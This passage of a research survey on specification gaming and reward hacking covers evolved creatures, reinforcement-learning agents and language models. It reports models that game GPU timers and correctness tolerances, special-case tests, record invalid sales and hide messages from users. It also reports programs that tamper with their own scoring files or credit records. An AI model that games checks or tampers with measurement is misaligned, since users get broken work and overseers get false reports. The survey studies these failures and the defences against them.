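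The same algorithm found another way to collect points in Q*bert, but sources disagree on whether it exploited a bug. The player waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows and dies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player loses a life but earns enough points from killing the enemy to gain an extra one, so the cycle can continue. If so, the game worked as designed and the algorithm exploited a loophole in the objective. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, attribute the behavior to a known bug in which the game does not count the jump as a lost life, which would make it a simulator exploit. The second account is probably better informed, since it identifies the bug as already known, but neither explains how the game's code handles the jump.

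### Hide-and-seek and StarCraft

Agents trained by reinforcement learning have exploited similar faults. In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, agents kept finding errors in the physics after the researchers had dealt with the hiders that ran away. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Later, the seekers learned to move a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, a tactic the researchers called box surfing.

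Box surfing was possible because an agent moved by applying a force directly to its own body, whether or not it was touching the ground. A person standing on a box cannot drag it along, because their feet push the box backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards. The simulated seekers did not need to push against anything to move, so they could pull the box along while standing on it.

Box surfing is a simulator exploit under the definition based on what the designers meant. They moved the agents by a direct force as a stand-in for walking or running, but on top of a box the force did something that neither can do. One could still argue that the simulator did exactly what was specified, since the designers chose to use this force instead of modelling the agents' legs.

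The hiders also found an error in the simulator. If they pushed a ramp into a corner of the playground at just the right angle, it went through the wall, and the seekers could no longer use it. Cheney's sinking robots gained energy from a similar error, in which the simulator failed to keep solid objects apart.

In early experiments for the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles for testing teams of agents, the researchers saw rewards rising and assumed that their agents were learning to fight. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, recalls that the agents had instead learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in computer player, which was fairly competent, then took over and won battles for them.

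The game and the training software each worked roughly as their makers expected, and the error was in how they fitted together. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues, who published the benchmark in 2019, changed the boundary rules so that the built-in player could no longer take over. Penalizing agents for leaving the area would have left the handover in place. This was a simulator exploit because the experiment was supposed to test the trained agents, but the simulator ran a different player for part of the battle. The evidence is a recollection, with no count of how many agents or training runs did this.

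### When the simulator is itself a neural network

Simulating a complicated game is slow, so one alternative is to train a neural network to predict what the game will do. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber did this with VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. One network compressed each image, and a second predicted what would happen next. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the predicted game. This was a reinforcement learning task, but they used an evolutionary optimizer, CMA-ES, which found an exploit.

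The controller scored well without learning to play Doom. In some runs, its movements kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs. Sometimes a fireball began to form and the controller's movements made it disappear. Movement can't do this in the real game, so a controller that relied on it would fail there.

The errors in this case came from what the simulator had learned, not from faulty code. A learned simulator predicts well in situations that resemble its training data, but may be badly wrong elsewhere. Its errors can make a controller look better or worse than it is, and the search keeps the controllers that look better.

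The effect can be large even if the errors average out to zero. Suppose 100 controllers would all survive for 500 steps in the real game, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 50 steps. The best predicted result will average about 625 steps, 125 more than any controller would achieve. This is the same winner's curse as in best-of-n sampling. A real search can produce an even larger overestimate, because it makes variations of the winner and moves farther into the region where the predictions are wrong.

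Ha and Schmidhuber had also given their controller the predictor's hidden state, the internal numbers used to predict the next moment. They compared this to letting a player read a game engine's memory. The controller could respond to details of the predictor that never appear on a player's screen, which made it easier to find movements that made the prediction wrong.

An optimizer can thus exploit a learned simulator's errors as it would exploit bugs, but the errors are harder to repair. Sims could correct his collision code once he found the faulty part. In a neural network, the error is spread over many weights, and adding training data from situations where the controller went wrong may leave the network just as inaccurate in others.

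### GPU code that only looks fast

For language models, the closest equivalents come from training them to write fast kernels, which are programs that run on graphics processors. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 250 tasks, each with a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The model writes a replacement, and the benchmark checks whether its outputs match the reference program's and measures how much faster it runs.

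In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write faster GPU programs, with the speedup as the reward. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time, but KernelBench, the benchmark used to measure the speedup, timed only the main stream. In the initial training, 82 of the model's 250 programs (32.8%) put work on additional streams, so the timer stopped while that work was still running. The overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold, although the actual speed of the computation had not changed.

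Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop this, so they changed the timer to wait for every stream to finish. This change applies the repair test, since the same programs lose their advantage under a correct timer. The final system had an average speedup of 3.12 over the reference programs and a median of 1.42.

GitHub users discovered a related trick, in which the program returned an object that looked like an answer but contained only instructions for computing it. The computation ran after the timer had stopped, when the benchmark compared the answer with the reference. The model also learned to store earlier results under the memory address of their input. When new data appeared at the same address, the program returned the old result. This should have failed the correctness check, but the check allowed small differences, and in a few cases the old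 result was close enough to pass.

KernelBench runs candidate code on a real GPU, not in a simulated world, and the fault was in the code that timed and checked it. Such a fault still counts as a simulator error, in the broad sense that includes arithmetic, if the checking code does not compute what its designer intended and the candidate has not modified it. The timer meets both conditions, as did the misread exit codes that let crashing patches pass under GenProg.

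Many reported cases of reward hacking in GPU code don't meet the conditions. In early experiments for *Kevin* (2025), another model trained by reinforcement learning, smaller models often copied the PyTorch reference or called it from their own program. This was an objective loophole because the timer and correctness check worked accurately, but the rules didn't exclude answers without a new kernel.

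Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, describe a program that combined a loophole with something closer to a simulator exploit. Code could earn a reward only if it contained a particular marker for Triton, a language for writing kernels. The program satisfied this rule by including a kernel with the marker, but it never called that kernel. It also skipped the real computation whenever PyTorch was in training mode, the default setting, which inflated its measured speedup. Like Ofria's organisms, it behaved differently in testing than it would have to in use. Liu and colleagues also examined AutoTriton, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning, and found hacks in about 10% of its programs for KernelBench's simplest tasks.

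### Rounding errors and tolerances

Arithmetic on a GPU involves rounding, so two correct programs rarely produce exactly the same digits. A checker therefore has to accept small differences. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a check that accepts an output y if it is close enough to the reference y*:

$$|y-y^*|\le a+r\,|y^*|,$$

with a and r both set to 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. The first term doesn't depend on the size of the correct answer. One task was softmax, an operation that turns a row of numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. Each row had 393,216 entries, so a typical correct entry was about 0.0000025, or 4,000 times smaller than a. A row of zeros would pass. One generated kernel wrote only 0.3% of the output, and its rows summed to 0.0026 instead of 1, but it passed with a speedup of 283.

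This borderline case is better classified as an objective loophole than as an arithmetic fault. The comparison carried out its formula correctly, but the formula didn't require the tolerance to shrink along with the answer. The case resembles an arithmetic fault because the tolerance, which the designer meant to allow for rounding errors, was large enough to cover the whole answer.

The model produced the kernel in ordinary sampling, with no training on speed or other optimization for the score. The kernel was therefore a bug that happened to pass, and nothing had selected for it. If developers used this benchmark as a training reward, the training algorithm would reinforce the faulty kernel very strongly.

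Lower precision gives a less drastic advantage. A GPU can usually calculate faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, but with larger rounding errors. *CuTeGen* (2026) examined kernels from CudaForge, a system that generates GPU code with language models, and found that it had lowered the precision in 24% of cases with a reported speedup. Many such kernels pass KernelBench's tests although their numerical behaviour differs from the reference. Whether this is gaming depends on the use, because not every problem needs all 32 bits. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU code, therefore permits lower precision in some problems if the output meets tight tolerances.

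Computers also round numbers to zero when they are too small to store, which is called underflow. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports a kernel that stopped early when underflow occurred. It was one of six kernels that automatic judges had flagged. A manual review cleared two, which had only used the task's stated dimensions to run faster, as a human engineer would. The other four disappeared when the model wrote its code without knowing the exact dimensions or the distribution of the input values. The underflow exploit therefore depended on knowing what the test data looked like, whereas Feldt's brakes reached their overflow by trial and error.

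The evidence for language models is thinner than for evolved creatures and game-playing agents. The clearest count, 82 of 250, comes from one project and one timer flaw. In the precision and underflow cases, researchers prompted models to write code but didn't train them on the flawed score, so these cases don't show that reinforcement learning leads models to exploit such errors. Hybrid search provides a closer parallel to Sims's swimmers. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) reports solar structures with levitating tiers and gains that came from the coarse steps of an optics simulator.

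### Speeds that the hardware rules out

The researchers looked into the softmax kernel only because a speedup of 283 was physically impossible. The operation consists mostly of moving data to and from memory, and no kernel can move the data faster than the hardware allows. SOL-ExecBench turns this into a general check. For each problem, it estimates the shortest possible running time as

$$T_{\min}=\max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right),$$

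and treats any kernel that appears to beat this limit as a reason to inspect both the estimate and the kernel. The estimate itself can be wrong, because it uses only the size of the data and ignores shortcuts that particular values make possible. A similar check for a physics simulator would compare a creature's energy with the work its motors had done, and Sims's twitching swimmers would probably have failed it.

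Repeating a measurement catches random disturbances but is less useful against exploits. When a program's speedup exceeded 3, Li and colleagues reran it on a second GPU and accepted the result if the two measurements differed by less than 10%. However, a program that hides its work from the timer will do so on both machines. Liu and colleagues capped the speedup that counted towards the reward at 3. This limits how strongly training reinforces an exploit, but a program that gets a threefold speedup from a timing error still gets the same reward as one that is really three times faster.

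A hack that produces only a small speedup can stay within the hardware's limits, so some checks look at what the program does instead of how fast it seems. Liu and colleagues recorded which kernels ran in training and evaluation modes, and rejected programs that ran none in either mode. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) combined automatic analysis of the code with a language model that judged whether the code was a hack.

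Even a record of what ran can mislead if it covers only the first run. SOL-ExecBench describes a program that used a PyTorch feature to record and replay a sequence of GPU operations. Because of a mismatch between two software libraries, the calculation ran during the recording but was missing from the replay. The first pass filled the output with correct results, and every timed replay did nothing and finished almost instantly.

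## How do optimizers exploit objectives that leave something out?

An objective loophole exists when the score is accurate but rewards the wrong thing, so correcting the physics or the timer does not remove it. Peter Krčah found two such loopholes in a row when he evolved simulated creatures to jump as high as possible.

### Creatures that scored without jumping

Lehman and colleagues recount that Krčah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that didn't move. If weight is evenly spread, the centre of gravity of a 15 cm jumper starts at 7.5 cm and peaks at about 14.5 cm. A 30 cm tower has its centre of gravity at 15 cm, so it scores higher without moving. Height is also easier to evolve than jumping, because every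 extra centimetre raises the score, while a jump needs several joints to push at the right moment.

Krčah had rewarded height when he wanted a gain in height. In the next experiments, he scored each creature by how far from the ground its initially lowest block got, so a motionless tower scored almost nothing. Some very tall creatures evolved anyway, and their jumps appeared to be nearly ten times better. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. At the start of the test, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The foot was the scored block, so a longer pole meant a higher score.

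The new measure used one block to represent the whole body. A third version could score the height of the creature's lowest point at each moment, so that lifting a foot would not raise the score while the head was on the ground. A tall creature could still exploit this version by quickly pulling its legs up towards its head. For an instant, every part of it would be well above the ground even though its centre of gravity was falling. To prevent this, the objective would also have to require the centre of gravity to rise.

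Patches like these leave other loopholes open because each one rules out only the last cheat. Krčah's second measure excluded the motionless towers he had seen, but it still allowed every other way of raising a block. Lehman and colleagues remark that evolution often finds it simpler to exploit a loophole than to achieve the real task. So after a patch, the search tends to find the next easiest body that scores well, which may still not jump.

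Karl Sims ran into a similar problem in the early 1990s, when he evolved creatures to move over land. He measured their fitness as their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over instead of developing limbs, and some added a somersault to keep moving. When a rigid tower topples, its centre of gravity moves sideways by about half its height, so a ten-metre tower with no working joints would average about half a metre per second.

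Sims let each creature settle before its movement counted. This removed the energy stored in a tall starting position, so creatures of any shape could no longer score by merely falling over. Krčah's pole creature used the same energy to somersault, since its falling head helped swing its foot upwards. His patch changed which part of the body counted but left that energy available. A settling period would probably have stopped the somersault too.

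### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Other objectives fail because they omit something that any expert takes for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved an optical system that was twice as good as two families of designs that earlier researchers had thought were probably optimal. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary search to infer the arrangement of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The search found layouts with very high scores, but an expert said that anyone with experience would reject them as chaotic piles of many-sided rocks.

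Schoenauer's fitness function was a standard criterion in geology. It presumably worked well for geologists because they only used it to compare layouts that already looked plausible. But a criterion that ranks sensible candidates correctly can still give its highest scores to absurd ones, which an optimizer, unlike a geologist, will try.

Tests written with human programmers in mind have the same weakness. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg, the program-repair system, on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. A human programmer would know that a sorting program must not lose its input, so the researchers had no reason to check for that.

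In an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune on how neural networks can learn new things without forgetting old ones, the objective did not specify how a network should get its answers. The researchers repeatedly showed each network several objects and rewarded or punished it for eating them. Which objects were poisonous changed at random every generation, so a network could not inherit the answer and had to learn it during its lifetime.

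Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could keep choosing correctly by reversing its most recent reward and eating every second object, without using any information about what the objects looked like. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

This repair changed the simulated world, but the objective was also flawed, because it gave the same score to a network that recognized poison and one that kept count. Like the hide-and-seek playground without edges, this case is debatable, since the experimenters may have meant the order to carry no information.

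### Points that an agent can collect again

The robot arm that flipped the Lego block used almost the same loophole as Krčah's pole creature, since both scores were based on the part of an object that started at the bottom. Krakovna and colleagues add that the arm earned reward only while it was not touching the block. This condition prevented the arm from earning reward by holding the block in the air, so the designers had already ruled out one shortcut when the arm found another.

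An agent that acts over many steps can also exploit a reward by collecting it repeatedly. The best-known example is the boat in the game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a high score meant a good race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course.

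The trained boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players. This was also more than a boat could score by finishing the course normally, so more training would not have taught it to race.

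In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this effect of capability more systematically. They built four environments with faulty rewards and varied model size, training time, observation noise and how finely the agents could control their actions. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

Designers often knowingly reward a stand-in for the real goal because the real goal gives an agent too little to learn from. In NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for winning alone. Researchers commonly use the game's score instead, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Dharna and colleagues report that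 in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the set of battles in which agents later handed control to the game's built-in player, had a loophole of the same kind. Its designers rewarded agents for reducing an enemy's health or shield, but units of one race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, recalls that the agents passed up chances to finish off these units, let the shields recover and then shot at them again. The agents could keep earning reward from the same unit this way until the battle ended, whereas killing it would have earned reward only once. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agents found a simulator exploit, a way out of the controlled area, after the researchers had fixed the shield reward.

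### Shaping rewards that cannot pay for a loop

Points for damage are a shaping reward, which an agent earns on the way to its goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a similar problem in an agent they trained to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

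Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are free of this problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, its extra reward is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where γ is the factor that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the extra reward is simply the change in potential. An agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A then receives

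$$[\Phi(B)-\Phi(A)]+[\Phi(C)-\Phi(B)]+[\Phi(A)-\Phi(C)]=0.$$

A pylon at B that gives 5 points on every visit adds 5 points to every lap, so no potential can reproduce this reward, however large the potential or long the loop.

In a lecture on this result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives a small version of the bicycle problem. The rider moves along a row of four positions and loses 1 point for each move between them. Reaching the goal from the last position earns 100 points. The designer could encourage progress either with a bonus of 3 points for each move towards the goal or with a potential that rises by 3 from one position to the next.

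| Extra reward | One move forward | One move back | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bonus for moving forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Potential | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the bonus, riding straight to the goal from the first position earns 106 points. A rider that goes back and forth passes this total after 107 round trips and can continue indefinitely. With the potential, moving forward is just as attractive, but moving back subtracts what moving forward added, so a round trip is as bad as it was without any extra reward.

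The result also holds when γ is less than 1. Adding up the discounted extra rewards over T steps makes all the potentials in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the agent continues forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. Every policy that starts in the same state then receives the same total extra reward, −Φ(s₀), so the policies keep their original order. Discounting may produce a small gain or loss on a single lap, but over the whole run circling earns no more extra reward than any other behavior. Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without this form will change the best policy in some environment.

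For the StarCraft agents, a suitable potential would be the negative of the enemies' total health and shields. The agents would still earn a reward for damage, but they would lose it when a shield recovered. Together with a reward for winning, this would encourage them to attack without making it worthwhile to keep an enemy alive.

The same change would not be enough in CoastRunners. The points for hitting targets were the boat's whole reward, although Krakovna and colleagues call them a shaping reward. If the game took the points back whenever a target reappeared, the boat would gain nothing by circling, but it would still have no reward for finishing. Potential-based shaping preserves the main reward's ranking of policies, so it cannot add a goal that the main reward leaves out. In NetHack, winning could serve as the main reward, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn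 to win in a reasonable time.

### Code written for the tests

A language model that writes programs can exploit an objective with code that works only on the inputs in the tests. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the only visible test uses the list 4, 9, 2. A program that returns 9 for this list and 0 for every other list passes. The model hasn't altered the test, which correctly records the output as 9, but the test doesn't check whether the program works on other lists. Hidden tests on other lists would remove the advantage of this shortcut. Editing the test would instead be measurement tampering, and hidden tests would help against that only if the model couldn't edit them too.

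Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, provoked special-casing in two of their eight settings, one with easy programming problems and one with hard ones. In each problem, they changed the expected output of one test to a subtly wrong answer. The model had three attempts, and after each one it saw the expected and actual output of every test. It could also give up by entering a command. They counted a solution as gaming if it passed every test, including the altered one.

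The other settings cover a wider range of behaviour. In a data-entry task, the file meant to describe one assignment was empty, and the model could invent an answer that passed a loose format check. A sales agent could meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. A customer-service agent could offer its rating link to friendly customers and withhold it from rude ones, and an email assistant could tell its user to ignore a message recommending a different assistant. Two multiple-choice settings offered a high score for a wrong answer or a harmful action.

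Not all of these are objective loopholes. Special-casing and the invented answer exploit checks that worked as designed, but the invalid sales are closer to measurement tampering, because the model puts false entries into the record that determines its score. Hiding a message from the user resembles rater exploitation. The overall rates therefore cover gaming in general, not just objective loopholes.

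To see what reinforcement learning contributes, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models whose weights are publicly available. Each pair was a model before and after training to reason through problems, such as DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. The later model gamed more often in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. The smallest increase was for OLMo 3, whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of two other reasoning models. The next smallest was 56%, for DeepSeek.

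The average increase was 301% in the three coding settings (the two with wrong tests and the data-entry task) and 43% in the other five. All four later models had trained on mathematics and coding problems with automatic checks, so they may have learned to game similar checks during training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also consider that the models may have learned a general style of reasoning that makes gaming more likely. The researchers can't separate the two explanations, partly because they had no access to the leading models' training environments.

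Some of the increase may also come from greater ability. The models without reasoning training had more trouble with complicated tasks such as data entry, and a model has to be able to get through a task to game it. The figures therefore can't show how much more inclined to game the later models were, though the increase still matters to people using them.

Among the leading models, mostly from 2025, Grok 4 gamed the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed the least. More reasoning effort raised the rate slightly. All six models in this comparison gamed more at high effort than at low, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them, and every model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting.

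The settings are artificial, and some are ambiguous. If a model reads in its prompt that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, it may choose that answer in an attempt to do what the user seems to want. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues concede that such ambiguities may remain, but in most settings at least one model rarely gamed, which suggests that the intended behaviour was clear enough. A few models also wrote that they might be in a test. The settings do not include long programming projects, where a model would have to find a loophole itself rather than encounter one the experimenters had planted.

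Simple instructions helped in some settings. When models were instructed to skip any assignment they couldn't complete, the rate of invented answers in the data-entry task fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. Explicit instructions not to use a particular exploit nearly eliminated false sales but reduced special-casing less. Writing such an instruction requires knowing the exploit in advance, a limitation it shares with Krčah's patch.

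### Loopholes in simulated laws

Laws and contracts also leave things out, and people have long looked for ways to comply with them while defeating their purpose. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems to test whether reinforcement learning would lead a language model to do the same. For 32 of these, they took real regulations that had contained loopholes and removed the amendments that authorities had later made to try to close them. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 put the same planted loopholes in fictional worlds.

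In each round of training, the model reads the rules, the scoring criteria and a list of loopholes already closed, and writes several plans. A second language model translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, calculates their consequences and scores the plan. The model in training can't see the list of actions or how the consequences are calculated. A plan that uses a closed loophole gets no reward. The others get a reward based on their rank, plus half a point if they beat the best score so far. Each successful loophole then goes on the list of closed loopholes.

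One simulated system is an airline's ticket rules, under which a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The trained model proposed buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection. It advised carrying only hand luggage, since checked bags would continue to the final destination, and not linking a frequent-flyer account to such bookings. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments the experimenters had removed.

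Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that had the same number of attempts but did not change the model's weights. Recall is the share of the withheld amendments that matched at least one of the model's plans, and precision is the share of its plans that matched an amendment.

| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, fictional worlds |
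|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Best-of-n sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with closures | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Hybrid search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real rules, but its recall was only 7.5 percentage points higher than that of best-of-n sampling. The untrained model could already find more than half of these loopholes, perhaps because its pretraining data described them. In the fictional worlds, where memory of real cases would be less useful, both best-of-n sampling and hybrid search did better than reinforcement learning. A transfer test gave the strongest evidence that training taught the model something general. On each of the other two sets, the best version of the model trained only on the real rules had recall more than 15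 points higher than models trained directly on that set.

The set-up strongly encouraged the model to look for loopholes, though nobody instructed it to. The prompt listed the loopholes already closed, and the extra half point went to plans that got around those fixes and still beat the record. The measure of success was also generous, since one broad plan could match many amendments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the language model that matched plans to amendments may give broad plans too much credit, although it agreed with human judgement in 93 of 100 sampled cases.

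A high score might also come from errors in the simulation instead of gaps in the rules. Human reviewers judged 89.8% of a sample of the simulator's translations into actions to be reasonable. In another check, the model in training could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that it was not exploiting the simulator. This check is weak because an optimizer can benefit from an error without predicting it, as Sims's swimming creatures did with errors in Euler integration.

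Multiplying the penalties in the scoring criteria by as much as 20 delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the loopholes in the real rules. When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the systems, scores mostly peaked early while the number of loopholes kept growing. In the systems for drug patents and credit cards, later plans kept the original exploit and adapted their wording to the loophole closures. Many closures had restricted the visible way of earning points without removing the gap that made it possible.

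## When do optimizers tamper with the measurement of their own success?

The language model that searched simulated laws for loopholes could propose any plan, but it could not alter the program that scored its plans. A candidate can tamper with the measurement of its success only if it has write access, meaning that it can alter a file, variable or sensor on which its own score depends.

Let $m$ be the state of the whole scoring apparatus, including test code, answer files, cameras and logs, and let $g$ stand for the measuring and scoring steps together. The score is then

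$$S(x)=g\bigl(T(x),\,m(x)\bigr),$$

where $m(x)$ indicates that the apparatus may depend on what the candidate does. If $m_0$ is the state in which the designer left it, the gain from tampering is

$$g\bigl(T(x),\,m(x)\bigr)-g\bigl(T(x),\,m_0\bigr).$$

The repair test measures this difference. For the sorting program that overwrote its answer file, the first term was 10 and the second was 4, so the difference was 6. Without write access, $m(x)$ equals $m_0$ for every candidate, so the difference is always zero.

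Besides write access, tampering requires the optimizer to come up with a candidate that changes the measurement, and the change must raise the score. A program that scrambles its answer file at random, for example, will usually fail its tests.

### Changing the reward function or its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can tamper with its reward. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the rule that turns information into reward, for example by editing the rule's source code. In input tampering, the agent leaves the rule intact but feeds it false information. A self-driving car would do this if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination and then stopped driving.

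In simplified form, their model of the reward at time $t$ has two steps:

$$O_t=O\bigl(s_t;\Theta^{O}_t\bigr),\qquad R_t=R\bigl(O_t;\Theta^{R}_t\bigr).$$

The state of the world, $s_t$, produces an observation $O_t$, which the reward function scores to give a reward $R_t$. The settings $\Theta^{O}_t$ determine how the observation relates to the world, and the settings $\Theta^{R}_t$ determine how the reward function scores the observation. Input tampering changes $\Theta^{O}_t$, and reward function tampering changes $\Theta^{R}_t$.

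Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering with a small grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks. The agent sees only four squares at a time and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. Whenever it steps on a particular square, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays there as it moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most by filling all four visible squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, where the reward function works correctly but counts the fakes because they are in its input.

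A robot changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head, so Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond the range of variation that the designer intended. They also define the relationship between the camera's image and the world in terms of the features that matter for the task. A camera with a picture in front of it still shows that picture accurately, but it no longer shows where the diamonds are.

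Their definition excludes objective loopholes. If the reward function mistakenly gives a high reward for some situation, an agent can collect that reward without changing either set of settings, as the boat that circled in CoastRunners did.

Everitt and colleagues work out when an agent benefits from tampering by drawing diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can benefit from changing something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. If there is no such path, tampering is ruled out. Finding a path doesn't show that tampering will happen, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* influence another. Likewise, the write-access condition can identify safe designs but can't predict how often an agent will tamper with an unsafe one.

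Isolating or encrypting the reward process would block the agent's means of tampering with it. Everitt and colleagues doubt that such barriers will hold forever against more capable agents, so they also look for designs in which tampering brings no benefit. One such design is an agent that judges its plans by its present reward function. Suppose an agent that values diamonds could rewrite its reward function to value rocks, which are easier to reach. Its present function assigns a lower value to a goal area full of rocks than to an empty one, so the agent would judge the rewrite to be a bad plan.

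This protects the reward function but not its input. One possible remedy for false inputs is to reward an agent according to its beliefs about the world. An agent that needs to predict what it will see after the fake diamonds disappear has a reason to keep track of the real ones. The reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly, and an agent could game it by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets.

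Both designs assume an agent that plans, or at least keeps an internal model of the world. An evolutionary algorithm compares only the scores that candidates have already received. If a program gets a high score by corrupting its own test, the algorithm keeps it.

### The deleted answer files

Lehman and colleagues describe a case of tampering in GenProg, a program-repair system. The fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files, and gave higher scores to closer matches. After several generations, many solutions with perfect scores suddenly appeared, although the programs were still clearly broken. One of them had deleted all the target files when it ran, and with those files missing, the test function gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers.

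This happened because the programs could delete the files and the test function treated a missing file as a perfect match. If the function had treated a missing file as a failure, deleting the files would have ruined every program's score, including that of the program that deleted them.

The peers' perfect scores also limit how far selection could favor the program that deletes the files. Suppose 40 programs run in turn, each is scored immediately after it runs, and the 17th deletes the files. The first 16 keep their accurate scores, while the 17th and the 23 after it all score perfectly. Selection then favors the 17th over the first 16, but not over the 23 that deleted nothing. If the files are still missing in the next generation, every program scores perfectly and the fitness function no longer guides the search.

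Other programs could therefore get perfect scores without inheriting the code that deleted the files. That would change if the experimenters restored the files only before each program ran. Programs that left the files alone would then be scored on their output, and a program that hadn't fixed the fault could get a perfect score only by deleting the files. Selection would spread the deleting code through the population. To prevent this, the experimenters would have to restore the files between each run and the comparison, or make them impossible to delete.

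This is a spontaneous case and the clearest evolutionary one, but it's a single anecdote.

### Eurisko and the stolen credit

An older story concerns Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat was developing in the early 1980s. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to make discoveries, and stored them as data that it could modify. Each of its concepts had named entries called slots. An article from the Alicia Patterson Foundation describes a slot called Worth, which had a maximum value of 1000. When Eurisko designed fleets for the science-fiction game Traveller, for example, the Worth of the energy gun started at 500 and fell to 100. Another slot, My Creator, recorded where a concept came from. At first it always contained Lenat's name, but the names of heuristics gradually replaced his as Eurisko created more concepts.

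According to LessWrong's article on Eurisko, one heuristic inserted its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, which caused Eurisko to use it more often. If this account is correct, the heuristic tampered with measurement, because its use depended on a record of its successes and it could write to that record. Restoring the true names would have removed its advantage.

The article is a secondhand account, but Lenat's own records support one part of it, that Eurisko attached credit to named heuristics. In the log of a run on 20 March 1981 (Lenat, 1981), the task of finding examples of perfect squares carries the note "CreditTo H7". We can't tell from an entry like this whether the heuristic deserved the credit.

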